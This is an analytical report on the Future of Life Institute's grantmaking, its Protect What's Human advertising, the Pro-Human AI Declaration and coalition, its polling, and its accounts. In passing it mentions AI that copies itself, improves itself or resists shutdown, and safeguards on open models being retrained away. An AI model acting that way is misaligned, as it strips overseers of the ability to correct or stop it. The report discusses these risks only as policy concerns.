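| Journalism | CalMatters and The Markup | Investigations, datasets, and tools for tracking AI companies' lobbying and campaign donations |
| Law | Institute for Security and Technology, with the Institute for Law & AI | Rules for weighing national security in antitrust cases |
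| Law | Review of AI-enabled mass surveillance | A study of laws and programmes, and of how governments could abuse them |
| Measurement | Index of authoritarian AI risks | A comparison of all kinds of government, including mature democracies |
| Measurement | Formation Research | Forecasts of permanent "lock-in" of power, and a test of how AI systems might contribute to it |
| Technical tools | Center for AI Safety | A further call for research on safeguards that users cannot remove from open models |
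| Technical tools | Mila, an AI institute in Montreal | Simulated social settings for testing defences against AI manipulation |
| Technical tools | OpenMined | A system that lets owners of data keep control of it and charge for its use |

FLI gave $350,000 to CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California, according to FLI's *CalMatters* (2025). The newsroom's planned tools will track AI companies' lobbying and could show, for instance, whether a legislator who voted against an AI safety bill had taken donations from those companies. FLI has an interest in such stories, since it campaigned for a safety bill in California and paid the law firm Dentons $439,130 in 2024 for strategic and lobbying advice. Readers would learn more if the tools also covered lobbying by groups like FLI. In 2026 FLI also gave $487,000 for reporting on large technology companies and governments, and it has no editorial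 control over that reporting, according to its *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026).

The antitrust project has the narrowest subject and may be the most immediately useful. It received $242,981, according to FLI's *Institute for Security and Technology*. If US regulators tried to break up a large AI company, the company could argue that this would help China, and judges and officials have little guidance on when to accept that argument. A clear rule would make it harder for a company to use national security as an excuse for a monopoly, and could also protect the company when the argument was sound.

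The surveillance review, which deals with governments, draws on research into terrorism and emergency powers. This is sensible because governments often acquire new powers in a crisis and keep them afterwards. The researchers plan to read existing studies, interview experts, and then identify weak points in present laws. The risk index would add a record of where AI is already helping governments become more authoritarian. Including mature democracies is wise because their citizens have the most to lose and may be the least watchful.

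Formation Research has the hardest task, because it aims to estimate the probability that some group or set of values becomes fixed in power for a very long time, and there are no past cases of permanent AI-driven rule to check its estimates against. The threat models could still be useful because they would make people state how each scenario might happen, but the numerical probabilities deserve much less trust.

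Mila's project has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its researchers can add manipulative AI accounts to a simulated election debate and test which defences work, without deceiving real voters. A defence that fails in the simulation is probably not worth using, but one that works there may still fail with real people, who trust their friends, get angry and share things they haven't fully read.

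OpenMined wants to change the terms on which AI companies use other people's work. At present a company copies a newspaper's archive, trains a model on it, and needs nothing more from the newspaper. In OpenMined's design the archive stays on the newspaper's own server, which answers the company's queries. The newspaper gets paid for each answer and can refuse to give one, so it would keep some power over the company for as long as its articles were useful to the company.

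AI companies have already copied much of what they need, which weakens this plan. A small publisher that charged too much would lose its customer to another publisher, and the owners of the largest archives would gain the most. FLI is paying only for a proof of concept, which can show that the software works but not that AI companies would agree to use it.

FLI has reported no results from these projects and describes only planned work. Projects that started in 2025 could run until 2028. The nine projects would do more to expose and analyse concentrated power than to create an alternative to it. None would design a public AI system or a loyal personal assistant, or work out how to share income when labour loses its value, which were among the most ambitious ideas in the call.

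### Checking the amounts

The reported total for the 13 awards is $5.6 million, 40% above the ceiling. OpenMined accounts for a large part of this. FLI recommended $1,661,750 for it (FLI, *OpenMined Foundation*, 2025), more than three times the top of the expected range.

The $5.6 million total is believable, but the known grants can't confirm it. OpenMined, CalMatters and the Institute for Security and Technology together account for $2.25 million, which would leave $3.35 million for the other ten projects, or about $335,000 each. That is well within the range FLI gave applicants. If FLI had kept to $4 million, the other ten would have averaged about $175,000, which is also possible.

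The tax returns do not settle it either. FLI's 2024 return, on Siviq, lists no grant to OpenMined, CalMatters, the Bulletin, the Center for AI Safety or the Institute for Security and Technology. This is consistent with FLI paying them in 2025, but its accounts for that year do not name recipients. If FLI paid all $5.6 million in 2025, about a fifth of its grant money that year went to work on power concentration.

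FLI may also have paid the grants through a donor-advised fund, as it told applicants it might do, which would keep them out of its own return. It renews support for longer projects one year at a time, after checking their progress. The published amounts are what FLI "recommended", and some recipients may not have received the full sum yet.

OpenMined's own return doesn't identify its donors, because charities can withhold donors' names from the public. The foundation started in 2024, raised $6.1 million that year and spent $2.4 million, according to the return on Siviq. FLI's award equals about 70% of a year's spending at that rate.

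### Sixteen small awards

FLI had already made some much smaller awards on related subjects. In July 2024 it announced 16 grants of $15,000 each, chosen from 130 entries across 39 countries (FLI, 2024). They totalled $240,000, about a seventh of OpenMined's award. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the Futures programme, said AI should "empower people everywhere, not further concentrate power within a handful of billionaires".

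Ten of the awards were for research on AI and the UN's development goals. Researchers in Kenya and South Africa studied how AI could reduce deaths in pregnancy and childbirth, and others in Nigeria and Ethiopia studied health more generally. Two projects in India dealt with heat and climate resilience, and one in Serbia dealt with teaching people about climate change. The other three, in Slovenia, Britain and Colombia, were about poverty, including the effect of AI on jobs.

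These projects address power concentration only indirectly. They support FLI's argument that AI can do much good without becoming superintelligent, and they give some attention to countries that the largest AI companies tend to neglect. But a Kenyan hospital that uses an American company's AI to treat mothers may become more dependent on that company, even if the AI saves lives.

The other six awards paid for different designs of global institutions to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI). Haydn Belfield of Cambridge proposed an international agency and a "CERN for AI", which would centralise AGI development as CERN does for particle physics. Joshua Tan of Metagov and Oxford proposed a network of publicly funded laboratories. Justin Bullock of the University of Washington proposed a global agency to manage AI projects, and Joel Christoph of the European University Institute proposed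 one to regulate them. José Villalobos Ruiz of the Institute for Law & AI worked on a treaty to prohibit misaligned systems, and Katharina Zuegel of the Forum on Information and Democracy worked on a "Fair Trade" label for AI.

A single world laboratory would end the race between companies, but whoever controlled it would control the world's most powerful technology. A network would spread that power but be harder to supervise. FLI paid the same $15,000 for each idea, which was reasonable at such an early stage. Its tax return lists payments of that size to Metagov and Legal Priorities, almost certainly for Tan's and Villalobos Ruiz's projects. It also lists $15,000 in grants to South America, which is consistent with the Colombian project.

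### Could FLI's own remedies concentrate power?

Licences, pauses and limits on open models could all strengthen the people FLI is worried about. Google could easily pay $5 million for a licence, but a university might not be able to. Licensing also lets officials decide who may have powerful AI, so a government could refuse its critics and exempt its own police. If the law bans companies from releasing the files needed to run a model, everyone else has to use AI on the owner's terms. Buterin has also warned of authoritarian outcomes.

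The case against a pause is weaker than the case against licences. A cap on model size, like the one Aguirre proposes, stops the leading companies first and gives everyone else time to catch up. But a pause that stopped all training at once would leave the current leaders with the best models while it lasted.

Restricting open models could do the most harm to people under repressive governments. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Fund* supports open-source tools for them because outsiders find it hard to check whether closed software is as secure as its maker claims. The foundation's *AI for Individual Rights* adds that activists who use open, private tools don't have to expose sensitive data to companies or regimes that could use it to track or imprison them. FLI fears that these same regimes will use AI for surveillance. But an activist doesn't need anything close to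 superintelligence to translate or summarise documents in secret, so a well-drafted law could restrict the most dangerous models and leave these tools alone.

FLI replies that open source is not a "panacea". Today's largest technology companies became powerful even though most of their core products had open-source alternatives, and the benefits of open projects often go to whoever has the most resources. For example, anyone can copy Android's basic code, but Google still runs the app store that most phone makers want. Computing power plays a similar role in AI, because someone who downloads a very large model still has to rent the machines to run it. FLI acknowledges that open source can make some companies less dependent on others.

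This is a good argument against the view that open models would solve the problem, but not against the more modest claim that power would be even more concentrated without them. A small company that can switch to an open model can resist a price rise, even if it has to rent computers to run the model.

FLI's alternative is "safe decentralization", its term for sharing decisions about AI widely while preventing dangerous systems from spreading. For example, representatives of several countries could vote on what a powerful model may do, while the model stays on guarded computers. FLI presented the idea to applicants as a research question, so it does not yet have a design to replace ordinary licences.

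The grant to the Center for AI Safety funds technical work on the problem. Anyone with an open model can now retrain it to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. If researchers found safeguards that survive retraining, FLI would have much less reason to restrict open release, and more people could safely run powerful models of their own.

For now, FLI's best defence is that its strictest rules would apply to only a handful of giant companies. But if regulators have to keep lowering Aguirre's cap as training methods improve, the rules would eventually reach universities and small businesses too.

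## How do its appeals to parents, workers and churches fit these threats?

In 2026 FLI campaigned to American voters, mainly about children, jobs and family life. It ran television advertisements in five states, drew up a declaration with unions, churches and conservative broadcasters, and held an assembly in Washington. The appeal to workers fits FLI's fear of concentrated power well. The appeal to parents fits less closely, and the campaign hardly mentions autonomous weapons. FLI still demands a prohibition on superintelligence, but the campaign includes it as one item in a long list of more familiar complaints.

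### The advertisements

FLI launched the Protect What's Human campaign on 9 February 2026 and said it could spend up to $8 million, more than all its marketing and communications cost in 2025. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, names Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina as the first states. Several of them were considering AI laws, and all five were due to elect a senator that November. Hardin presented the campaign as an answer to the political committees through which technology companies were backing candidates. (Buterin objected to FLI's political campaigning the following month.)

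FLI spent $1.2 million on television, streaming and online advertising in North Carolina, according to the local news site Cardinal & Pine (2026). There were two one-minute advertisements, "Wisdom" and "Hands", and *Protect what's human* (Combs, 2026) quotes the narration of both. In one, presumably "Wisdom", the narrator asks whether the next generation will have the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us", and whether they will be able to think for themselves. The narrator adds that machines cannot raise children. "Hands" shows farmers and carpenters at work, and the narrator says that no machine can feel proud of its labour or give a boy a sense of right and wrong. It ends with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI."

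None of the lines that FLI and journalists have quoted mentions superintelligence, extinction or weapons, and none specifies what the regulation should be. A viewer who agreed that someone should regulate AI might have in mind anything from a warning label on chatbots to a ban on the most advanced systems.

Aguirre filled some of the gap in his interview with Cardinal & Pine. He said companies were aiming AI at replacing people "as companions, as therapists, as lovers" as well as at work. He then listed the risks in order of size, from individuals and families up to "the human race as a whole", and gave the country "a year or two to get a handle on things". The interview therefore mentions the largest danger, but only after harms to individuals, such as a lonely teenager.

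Aguirre proposed outside testing before release, as for a new drug. He said a company can now give a chatbot to several hundred million people without anyone knowing whether it makes them more likely to consider suicide. In Cardinal & Pine's paraphrase, he thought the fixes were fairly simple, because developers would make their systems safe if the law required it. That is believable for a chatbot, but in *Control Inversion* he argues that no developer could make superintelligence controllable, whatever the law requires. A voter who heard only the message about chatbots would think AI safety a much easier problem than Aguirre does.

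### The declaration and its coalition

FLI had meanwhile assembled some unlikely allies. In January 2026 it invited about 90 people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, and none of them knew who else was coming until they arrived. The guests included church leaders, conservative academics, union officials, progressive organisers and supporters of President Trump, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a Verge report reprinted by the Institute for Family Studies. Aguirre opened the meeting by telling them that 95% of both Democrats and Republicans want AI regulated. He was probably interpreting FLI's 2025 poll loosely, as Tegmark had.

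The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI released on 4 March. It has 33 principles in five parts, although AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counts 34. The coalition worked on the text in several workshops, but FLI wrote the preamble, according to a version from the meeting posted on Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* website. The preamble supplies the declaration's unifying idea, a "race to replace" in which companies first replace people as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions", then in most jobs, then in making decisions, until power lies with "unaccountable institutions and their machines".

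The declaration now has 908 individual signatories and 313 organisations. The signatories are unusually varied. They include the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, Steve Bannon and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Among the organisations are the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. The number of organisations is less impressive than the names at the top, because several organisations appear twice and the list also includes a network that searches for extraterrestrial intelligence and a firm called B+N Integrated Facility Services.

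A count of the harms in the advertisements and the declaration shows how much FLI's emphasis depends on the audience. (Some principles name more than one harm and count more than once.)

| Harm | Quoted lines of the advertisements | Principles in the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Both | 3 |
| Family and friendship | Both | 1 |
| Jobs | "Hands" | 1 |
| Loss of human control | Only loosely ("we should have a say") | 6 |
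| Concentrated power | Neither | 6 |
| Weapons | Neither | 1, on weapons of mass destruction |
| Human extinction | Neither | None |

The declaration is much closer to FLI's older concerns than the advertisements are. Six of the seven principles in its first part are about control, including an off-switch for powerful systems and a rule against designing AI that can copy itself, improve itself without people, or resist shutdown. The second part consists of six principles on concentrated power, though one of them, on solving real problems, has little to do with power. The declaration does not name extinction, but its preamble mentions an "influential fringe" that wants to replace humanity, and one principle would bring criminal penalties for executives who cause catastrophic harm.

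Jobs get surprisingly little space in the text, considering that unions signed it. The preamble warns about them, but the only principle that mentions work says that decisions about AI's role in it need democratic support. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest US union federation, attached a statement to fill the gap. The statement calls work "an essential element of human dignity" and asks for eight policies, including stronger bargaining rights and a voice for workers in AI research. It endorses the "spirit" of the principles and their five headings, but also stresses that AI has limits and does not supersede workers' knowledge and experience. FLI, by contrast, worries that AI will soon be able to do almost everything workers do.

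Autonomous weapons are the strangest omission from the coalition's text. A week before its release, Tegmark asked Congress to limit them by law and called such limits "overwhelmingly popular". The text was probably settled by then, but FLI had been campaigning on the subject for a decade when the coalition met. The text's only clause on weapons would stop AI from controlling weapons of mass destruction. That covers the nuclear scenario in *Artificial Escalation* but not the drones in *Slaughterbots*.

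### Sanders, Bannon and China

On 15 September FLI held the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day meeting in Washington. FLI's *Communications* puts attendance at more than 650. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) describes the aim as getting Congress to move faster. Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". Bannon then said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

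Sanders and Bannon agreed about the power of technology companies but disagreed about China, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted first to "quarantine" the whole industry from the Chinese Communist Party, giving China no chips or American technology, and then to turn to rules at home.

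This split in the coalition is awkward because Congress alone can pass a law against manipulative chatbots, but FLI's prohibition on superintelligence also requires an agreement with China. Bannon's supporters might vote for every domestic rule in the declaration and still oppose that agreement. The assembly was therefore better evidence of support for curbing American companies than for a worldwide limit on superintelligence.

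### What the voters said

FLI also paid for and ran an online poll of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February. The sample had about as many Trump voters as Harris voters, and the margin of error was 4.7 percentage points. FLI gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, which included questions about politicians who do not exist.

Part of the poll asked people to choose between two opposing statements, as FLI's *New Poll* (2026) explains. In the main pair, Statement A described AI that serves people, with humans in charge, limits on concentrated power, protection for children, strong privacy rights and accountable companies. Statement B described fast progress with few heavy rules, in which safety comes mostly from engineering and markets decide what works. A won by 80% to 10%, and by 73% to 14% among Trump voters. The narrower pairs gave similar results:

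| Statement that FLI supports | Chose it | Chose the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| AI must stay under human control | 77% | 11% |
| AI must not replace relationships, and children need extra protection | 73% | 15% |
| Companies must answer for harms | 72% | 15% |
| Policy should prevent monopolies and share the benefits | 69% | 16% |

In the main pair, A combines so many attractive things that someone who cared only about privacy, or only about children, had a reason to choose it. FLI's summary of A doesn't mention any drawbacks, such as slower medical research or more expensive services. The lopsided result therefore shows that voters dislike the idea of leaving AI to the market, but not which rules they would accept if those rules had drawbacks.

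Voters also rated individual principles, and FLI's publicity misreported the results. Hardin (2026) wrote in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that the most popular principle, with 83%, was that humanity must remain in control of AI, and that the second, with 77%, was that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment. But FLI's fuller account of the poll gives 85% for people's authority to understand and override AI, 83% each for an off-switch and for honest claims by companies, and 78% for AI that identifies itself as artificial. The principle on exploiting children tied with four others at 77%, so it was joint fifth at best. The error may have been careless, but it moved the exploitation of children, the subject of the advertisements, up the ranking.

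Only 77% of respondents agreed that companies must not exploit children, though hardly anyone favours exploiting them. Many people evidently won't agree with even a mild principle, so 69% is a high level of agreement with prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. Alternatively, respondents may have been agreeing with anything that sounded protective, in which case neither figure means much. The sponsor wrote its own questions, so it can't easily rule this out.

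FLI did not ask voters to rank extinction against their other worries. Its closest question was about the principle on superintelligence, which drew the least support of the 19 principles whose results FLI published, although a few others were within the margin of error. Only 9% disagreed with it, and more than a fifth took neither side. Combs, describing the public mood when the campaign began, traced Americans' fears to lost jobs and to AI tools in the wrong hands. This is fairly weak evidence that voters care less about extinction, but it suggests why a campaigner who wanted their attention would start with another issue.

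### Paying for allies

FLI had been giving money to some of these constituencies before it advertised to the public. It offered up to $5 million through its Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI programme to educate and involve groups such as unions and parents. It put out a separate call for religious projects, on the grounds that most people in the world belong to a traditional religion but discussions of AI strategy largely leave religious views out. It wants to help believers express their hopes and fears about AI and "resist the harms". A third programme, the Digital Media Accelerator, pays online creators who explain AI developments to their audiences.

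Three of FLI's 2025 institutional grants follow the same pattern. One supported the project "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" at an institute that studies marriage, parenting and child well-being, almost certainly the Institute for Family Studies. Another went to Organized Intelligence, a faith-based initiative in Utah that discusses what AI means for religious ideas about being human. The third paid HITRECORD, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's company, for films and other digital content about the opportunities and risks of AI.

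All three then joined the coalition. The Institute for Family Studies and Organized Intelligence signed the declaration, Gordon-Levitt signed it as HITRECORD's founder, and Hardin's press release quoted a senior fellow of the institute at length. OpenMined, which received FLI's largest known award on power concentration, signed too, and so did the Windfall Trust, where Aguirre is on the board. Their signatures are weaker evidence of the movement's breadth than those of people with no ties to FLI, though they may well have agreed with FLI before they took its money, since funders tend to choose people who do.

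The grants also have a more practical use, because a pastor who has spent a year thinking about AI would be a much better messenger to an evangelical congregation in Kentucky than a physicist from California. FLI publishes religious material itself, including an essay on AI and the Protestant view of work and a guide to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. Its representatives visited the pope in autumn 2026.

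### Deepfakes and child safety

Some of FLI's work on nearer harms began before the 2026 campaign. In its Ban Deepfakes campaign, FLI joined other organisations in asking lawmakers to disrupt the "supply chain" of deepfakes (convincing fake images, recordings or videos of real people). The supply chain presumably includes the companies that build and host the tools. If a schoolboy makes a fake nude picture of a classmate, the law can punish him, but others can still use the app. Holding the developer responsible is also FLI's approach to advanced AI.

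The institute's child-safety proposals in the 2026 declaration would bar companies from using emotional attachment to exploit children, require chatbots to pass tests for their effect on suicidal thoughts and mental illness, and allow criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children. Megan Garcia, who brought the first US lawsuit against a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, endorsed both the advertisements and the declaration. By then she had settled the case with Google and Character.ai.

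In March, Governor Ron DeSantis told Florida's agencies to work with FLI on a training course for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting harm from AI companions. By September, FLI was also running Exhibit AI, a website that tracks lawsuits over this kind of harm. FLI announced the site in a newsletter, *Dangerously close*.

### Tactic or conviction?

One reading is that FLI uses popular worries to win support for controls on superintelligence. The declaration partly supports this. Its principle on superintelligence repeats the demand of the *Statement on Superintelligence* almost word for word, so a church that signed for the sake of children also signed FLI's most ambitious policy. FLI combines the messages on its website, telling visitors that companies are building "increasingly powerful and uncontrollable AI systems designed to replace humans". Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace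 Humans* (2026), the mass petition for the declaration, lists complaints about spying, addicted children and rising energy bills, but says near the top that AI should "enrich humanity, not wipe us out".

Aguirre also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate alliance of more than 50 organisations. Its stated tasks include developing campaigns using "messaging proven to move people from concern to action". People who test messages this way know that the most effective one may not be about the danger they fear most.

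FLI's staff adjust their message to the audience. In September, Aguirre and Brakel responded to governments at the UN by demanding a halt to, or limits on, AI self-improvement. After the midterm elections in November, Michael Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, said in his *Statement* (2026) that "the pro-human movement is winning". He accused AI companies of selling "companions for children" and "replacement for workers" and of forcing data centres on communities, but did not mention superintelligence. The declaration has no principle on data centres. Kleinman counts people who voted against a data centre because of their electricity bills as part of the movement without asking them, and they may think superintelligence is nonsense.

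These appeals aren't deceptive, since anyone can find the clause on superintelligence in the declaration. Every broad campaign leads with what its listeners already care about. But this approach limits what FLI can claim to have won when a candidate who promised to regulate AI gets elected.

The other reading is that FLI now cares about more things. Training crisis counsellors in Florida will not slow the development of superintelligence, and neither will the brief FLI filed in The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. FLI said as early as 2023 that job losses and discrimination were "deeply concerning". In early November 2026, its home page still referred to steering technology away from "extreme large-scale risks". The page now opens with "Fighting for a human future."

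FLI barely had to widen its concerns to appeal to workers. Aguirre told Cardinal & Pine that an AI system could do most of what a worker does "for cents per hour", even if less well, and that people would then see that they had no economic value. FLI made the same argument in its 2024 call for proposals on power concentration.

Child safety is harder to fit into FLI's three AI threats and is mostly an addition to them. A companion app can ruin a family without giving its owner decisive power over anyone else, and a dozen small firms could each do the same damage. There is some overlap, because FLI counts control over information as a form of power. A company whose chatbot is the closest confidant of millions of teenagers would have a good deal of influence over what they believe.

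The two causes do need some of the same things from a regulator. An agency that can keep a chatbot off the market until it passes a safety test already has the staff, legal powers and experience of refusing approval that it would need for more dangerous systems. But a test before *release* comes too late for a system that could escape control during development. The declaration therefore calls for highly autonomous systems to be reviewed before development begins. Congress could easily require the test, which parents understand, and forget about the earlier review.

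FLI has probably widened its concerns while keeping superintelligence at the top. Its leaders spent the autumn of 2026 attacking self-improving AI, and the deadline of a year or two that Aguirre gave in North Carolina makes more sense for superintelligence than for chatbots, which had been harming children for some time. FLI may soon have to choose between these concerns. The Trump administration wants to stop states from regulating AI on their own. If Congress offered strict protection for children in exchange, many parents' groups would be tempted to accept, and FLI would have to decide whether to oppose them.

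## Does its grant money follow its campaigns?

FLI's grants follow its campaigns only loosely. It campaigns hardest against superintelligence, but its grants on power concentration are about as large as its grants on loss of control, and either can come first depending on how one classifies them. It has campaigned on autonomous weapons for more than a decade but has given almost no grants for that work. Biotechnology, one of its three official focus areas, gets just as little. These comparisons use only awards whose amounts are public, which for 2025 cover at most slightly more than a third of the money.

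### Grants and other spending, year by year

FLI's audited accounts separate grants from the cost of its own programmes (in millions of dollars):

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to other charities | 9.2 | 7.3 | 26.7 |
| FLI's own programmes | 6.1 | 8.6 | 17.6 |
| – of which marketing and communications | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Management | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Total | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 |

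FLI first reported $9.9 million in grants for 2023, then lowered the figure by $657,759. That is within a dollar of the amount listed as "contracts and awards" in its revised accounts. FLI evidently moved this spending from grants to its own programmes. This also explains why FLI elsewhere gives $8.4 million for grantmaking in 2024, when contracts and awards came to another $1.2 million. Contracts and awards, which probably include contest prizes, reached $2.0 million in 2025.

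The 2023 total has a bigger problem, which is that hardly any of it went to outsiders. Grantable, another site that summarises tax returns, counts four American grants in FLI's return for 2023 and shows that their total fell by 29.7% the next year, to $6.3 million. The 2023 total must therefore have been about $8.94 million. Kindora lists the individual grants under the wrong years, but only one set of four adds up to that sum:

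- $6,511,558 to the Lightcone Foundation
- $2,100,000 to the Improve the News Foundation
- $292,264 for projects at Teesside University, the UQAM Foundation and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis
- $35,000 to The Future Society

Lightcone and Improve the News, both related organisations, together received 94% of FLI's grant money in 2023. Lightcone gave FLI $4.25 million in the same year, so some of the money went back and forth between them.

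But the Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists a quite different set of 16 grants for that year, worth $8.6 million, with none to Lightcone or Improve the News. Nearly all of these must have been paid from an account other than FLI's, most likely the donor-advised funds at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, whose grants would not appear in FLI's return. If so, the founders have already spent a good part of that reserve.

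FLI did not choose these grants alone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs joint funding rounds for Tallinn and other donors. *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs* lists $358,000 for the research company Ought, the same amount as in FLI's annual report. It lists $2,028,000 for FAR AI, a safety research group, with $170,000 of that in brackets, probably an advance. FLI reports $1,858,000, which is the total minus the bracketed amount. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of AI Impacts* lists joint donations of $162,000 from FLI and $179,000 from Tallinn to the forecasting group AI Impacts, and FLI's report also lists the $162,000.

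The Future of Life Institute (FLI) appears to have spent 2023 funding related organizations if you read its tax return, and funding AI safety if you read its annual report. Each document is accurate about some of the money that FLI's founders control.

### Who received the 2025 increase?

FLI's grants rose by $19.5 million in 2025, and most of the increase cannot be traced to particular recipients. FLI's list for the year highlights eight institutional grants. Separate notices, titled with the recipients' names, give amounts for six of them:

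- *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026): $1,950,000 in general support
- *Institute for Family Studies* (2026): $550,000 for "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI"
- *Bureau of Investigative Journalism*: $487,000 for the reporting project "Unmasking AI"
- *Foresight Institute* (2026): $485,000 for Existential Hope, a programme that develops hopeful visions of technology
- *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026): $174,000 for Organized Intelligence
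- *Talos Network* (2026): $129,000 for fellowships in European AI policy

These grants total $3.8 million. The other two went to HITRECORD and to CARMA, a research and advocacy group focused on the risks of advanced AI. FLI has not published the amounts of those two grants.

The open competitions account for more. If FLI paid all 13 awards on power concentration in 2025, they add $5.6 million. FLI also offered up to $5 million for involving the public through *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, which had a February 2025 deadline. Even if FLI paid both in full that year, $12.3 million remains unaccounted for.

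Fellowships can't explain that gap. Thirty fellows at $100,000 each, tuition included, would cost $3 million a year. So either CARMA or HITRECORD received a very large grant, or FLI made several substantial grants that it did not highlight.

The money could have gone to related organisations again, but this is less likely than in 2023. The related-party note in FLI's accounts lists the $45.2 million FLI received from Lightcone and some shared costs, but no grants from FLI to related organisations. A grant of several million to the Future of Life Foundation, for example, should have appeared there. The note does not mention Improve the News, so FLI could still have made a grant to it.

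FLI owed only $43,000 in unpaid grants at the end of 2025, so it had already paid out nearly all of the $26.7 million, and the increase also doesn't come from recording future payments early. Some of it could still reflect a change in how FLI gives. If FLI used to give through donor-advised funds and now pays grantees directly, its accounts would show a larger increase than its grantees saw. FLI's tax return for 2025 should settle much of this, since it has to list the American recipients.

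### The grants by threat

Under a strict classification, a grant counts towards a threat only if FLI names that threat in its description of the grant, or if the recipient works only on that threat. Grants for which FLI names several threats or none count as general, and those meant mainly to inform or organise the public count as public engagement.

A looser rule assigns each award to the threat it most closely matches. Most general support for AI safety and governance groups then moves to loss of control, which many of these groups were founded to address. The rule divides the Federation of American Scientists' $1.5 million equally among its four subjects.

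Both columns count awards from 2021 to 2025 at the value FLI published, whoever's account paid, and fall back on tax returns where FLI gave no figure. They leave out related organisations. The amounts are in millions of dollars:

| | Strict rule | Share | Looser rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 4.6 | 16% | 10.6 | 37% |
| Autonomous weapons | 0 | 0% | 0.4 | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 3.0 | 10% | 3.4 | 12% |
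| Power concentration | 6.3 | 22% | 6.9 | 24% |
| Public engagement | 1.2 | 4% | 0.7 | 3% |
| Biotechnology | 0 | 0% | 0.4 | 1% |
| General or unclear | 13.6 | 47% | 6.4 | 22% |
| Total | 28.7 | | 28.7 | |

(Small differences come from rounding.)

Under the strict rule, the whole figure for loss of control comes from five grants made in 2023. They went to FAR AI, Redwood Research, Ought, the Alignment Research Center team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, and a group that supports Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. The figure for power concentration is the sum of the 13 competition awards and $650,000 for two groups that FLI lists under that heading, the AI Objectives Institute and the Collective Intelligence Project. The figure for nuclear war is the minimum FLI set aside for its ten research projects.

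The largest general item is $3.8 million over two years to IASEAI, which wants AI systems to be "guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". One reason to count the money under loss of control is that FLI demands something very close to a guarantee of safety before anyone builds superintelligence. But "ethically" could also cover work on biased hiring software or mass surveillance, and general support can pay for any of it. Counting IASEAI under loss of control accounts for nearly two thirds of the difference between the two columns for that threat.

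CARMA raises the same difficulty. Its mission, to lower the risks of "transformative AI" to society and the environment, fits loss of control best but is broader. CARMA also operates under a sponsor, Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs, rather than as a separate charity. A tax return may therefore list only the sponsor, and a reader could easily mistake the grant for an environmental one.

The Talos Fellowship trains people for jobs in European AI policy. A fellow might go on to draft rules for testing the most advanced models or to work on competition law, and FLI could not know which when it gave the money. It is general under the strict rule and counts towards loss of control under the looser one. (FLI is also among the organisations where Talos places its fellows, so it gets some help in return.)

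"Unmasking AI" could fit in three categories. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's reporters will examine relations between governments and large technology companies, which is a question of concentrated power, as well as ethical risks and "systemic AI threats". They ultimately aim to raise public awareness and change policy. The grant counts as public engagement under the strict rule because its purpose names several dangers and its method is journalism. It counts as power concentration under the looser rule because its description lists that subject first. At $487,000, the grant is too small to affect the ranking either way.

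Adding the $8.3 million that FLI has given the Improve the News Foundation would raise the total for power concentration to about $14.5 million under the strict rule and $15.2 million under the looser one, well ahead of loss of control in both cases. The case for leaving that money out is that FLI's leaders were in effect funding an organisation of their own.

The missing fellowships would instead add to the total for loss of control. FLI limits its technical fellowships to existential risk from AI and excludes work on lesser accidents, so nearly all of that money belongs under loss of control. In 2023 it chose three doctoral fellows and one postdoctoral fellow. A doctoral award lasts five years, according to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, so the three doctoral fellows' stipends and expenses could come to $750,000 before tuition. Three cohorts of that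 size would be enough to put loss of control above power concentration under the strict rule.

According to FLI, it also joined a 2024 SFF round on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which are chips with built-in limits on how people can use them. FLI did not publish how much it contributed, but that money would also count towards loss of control.

First place is therefore uncertain, but autonomous weapons and biotechnology are at the bottom of the table, with no more than a tiny share of the known awards under any reasonable rule. The Peace Research and Education Program's $350,000 is the only recent award that might have been for work on weapons, and it probably had another purpose. Its notice appeared one day after Future of Life Institute's *Formation Research* (2025), which covers an $80,300 award on power concentration, so the two awards probably belong to the same competition.

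Announced budgets are a poor substitute for these figures. FLI's awards on power concentration went well over the announced ceiling. The $25 million announced in 2021 was a plan for several years, as FLI explained on its podcast, and FLI has never published how much of it was spent. Longterm Wiki nevertheless counts all $25 million as grants FLI has "distributed".

### What FLI spends on its own campaigns

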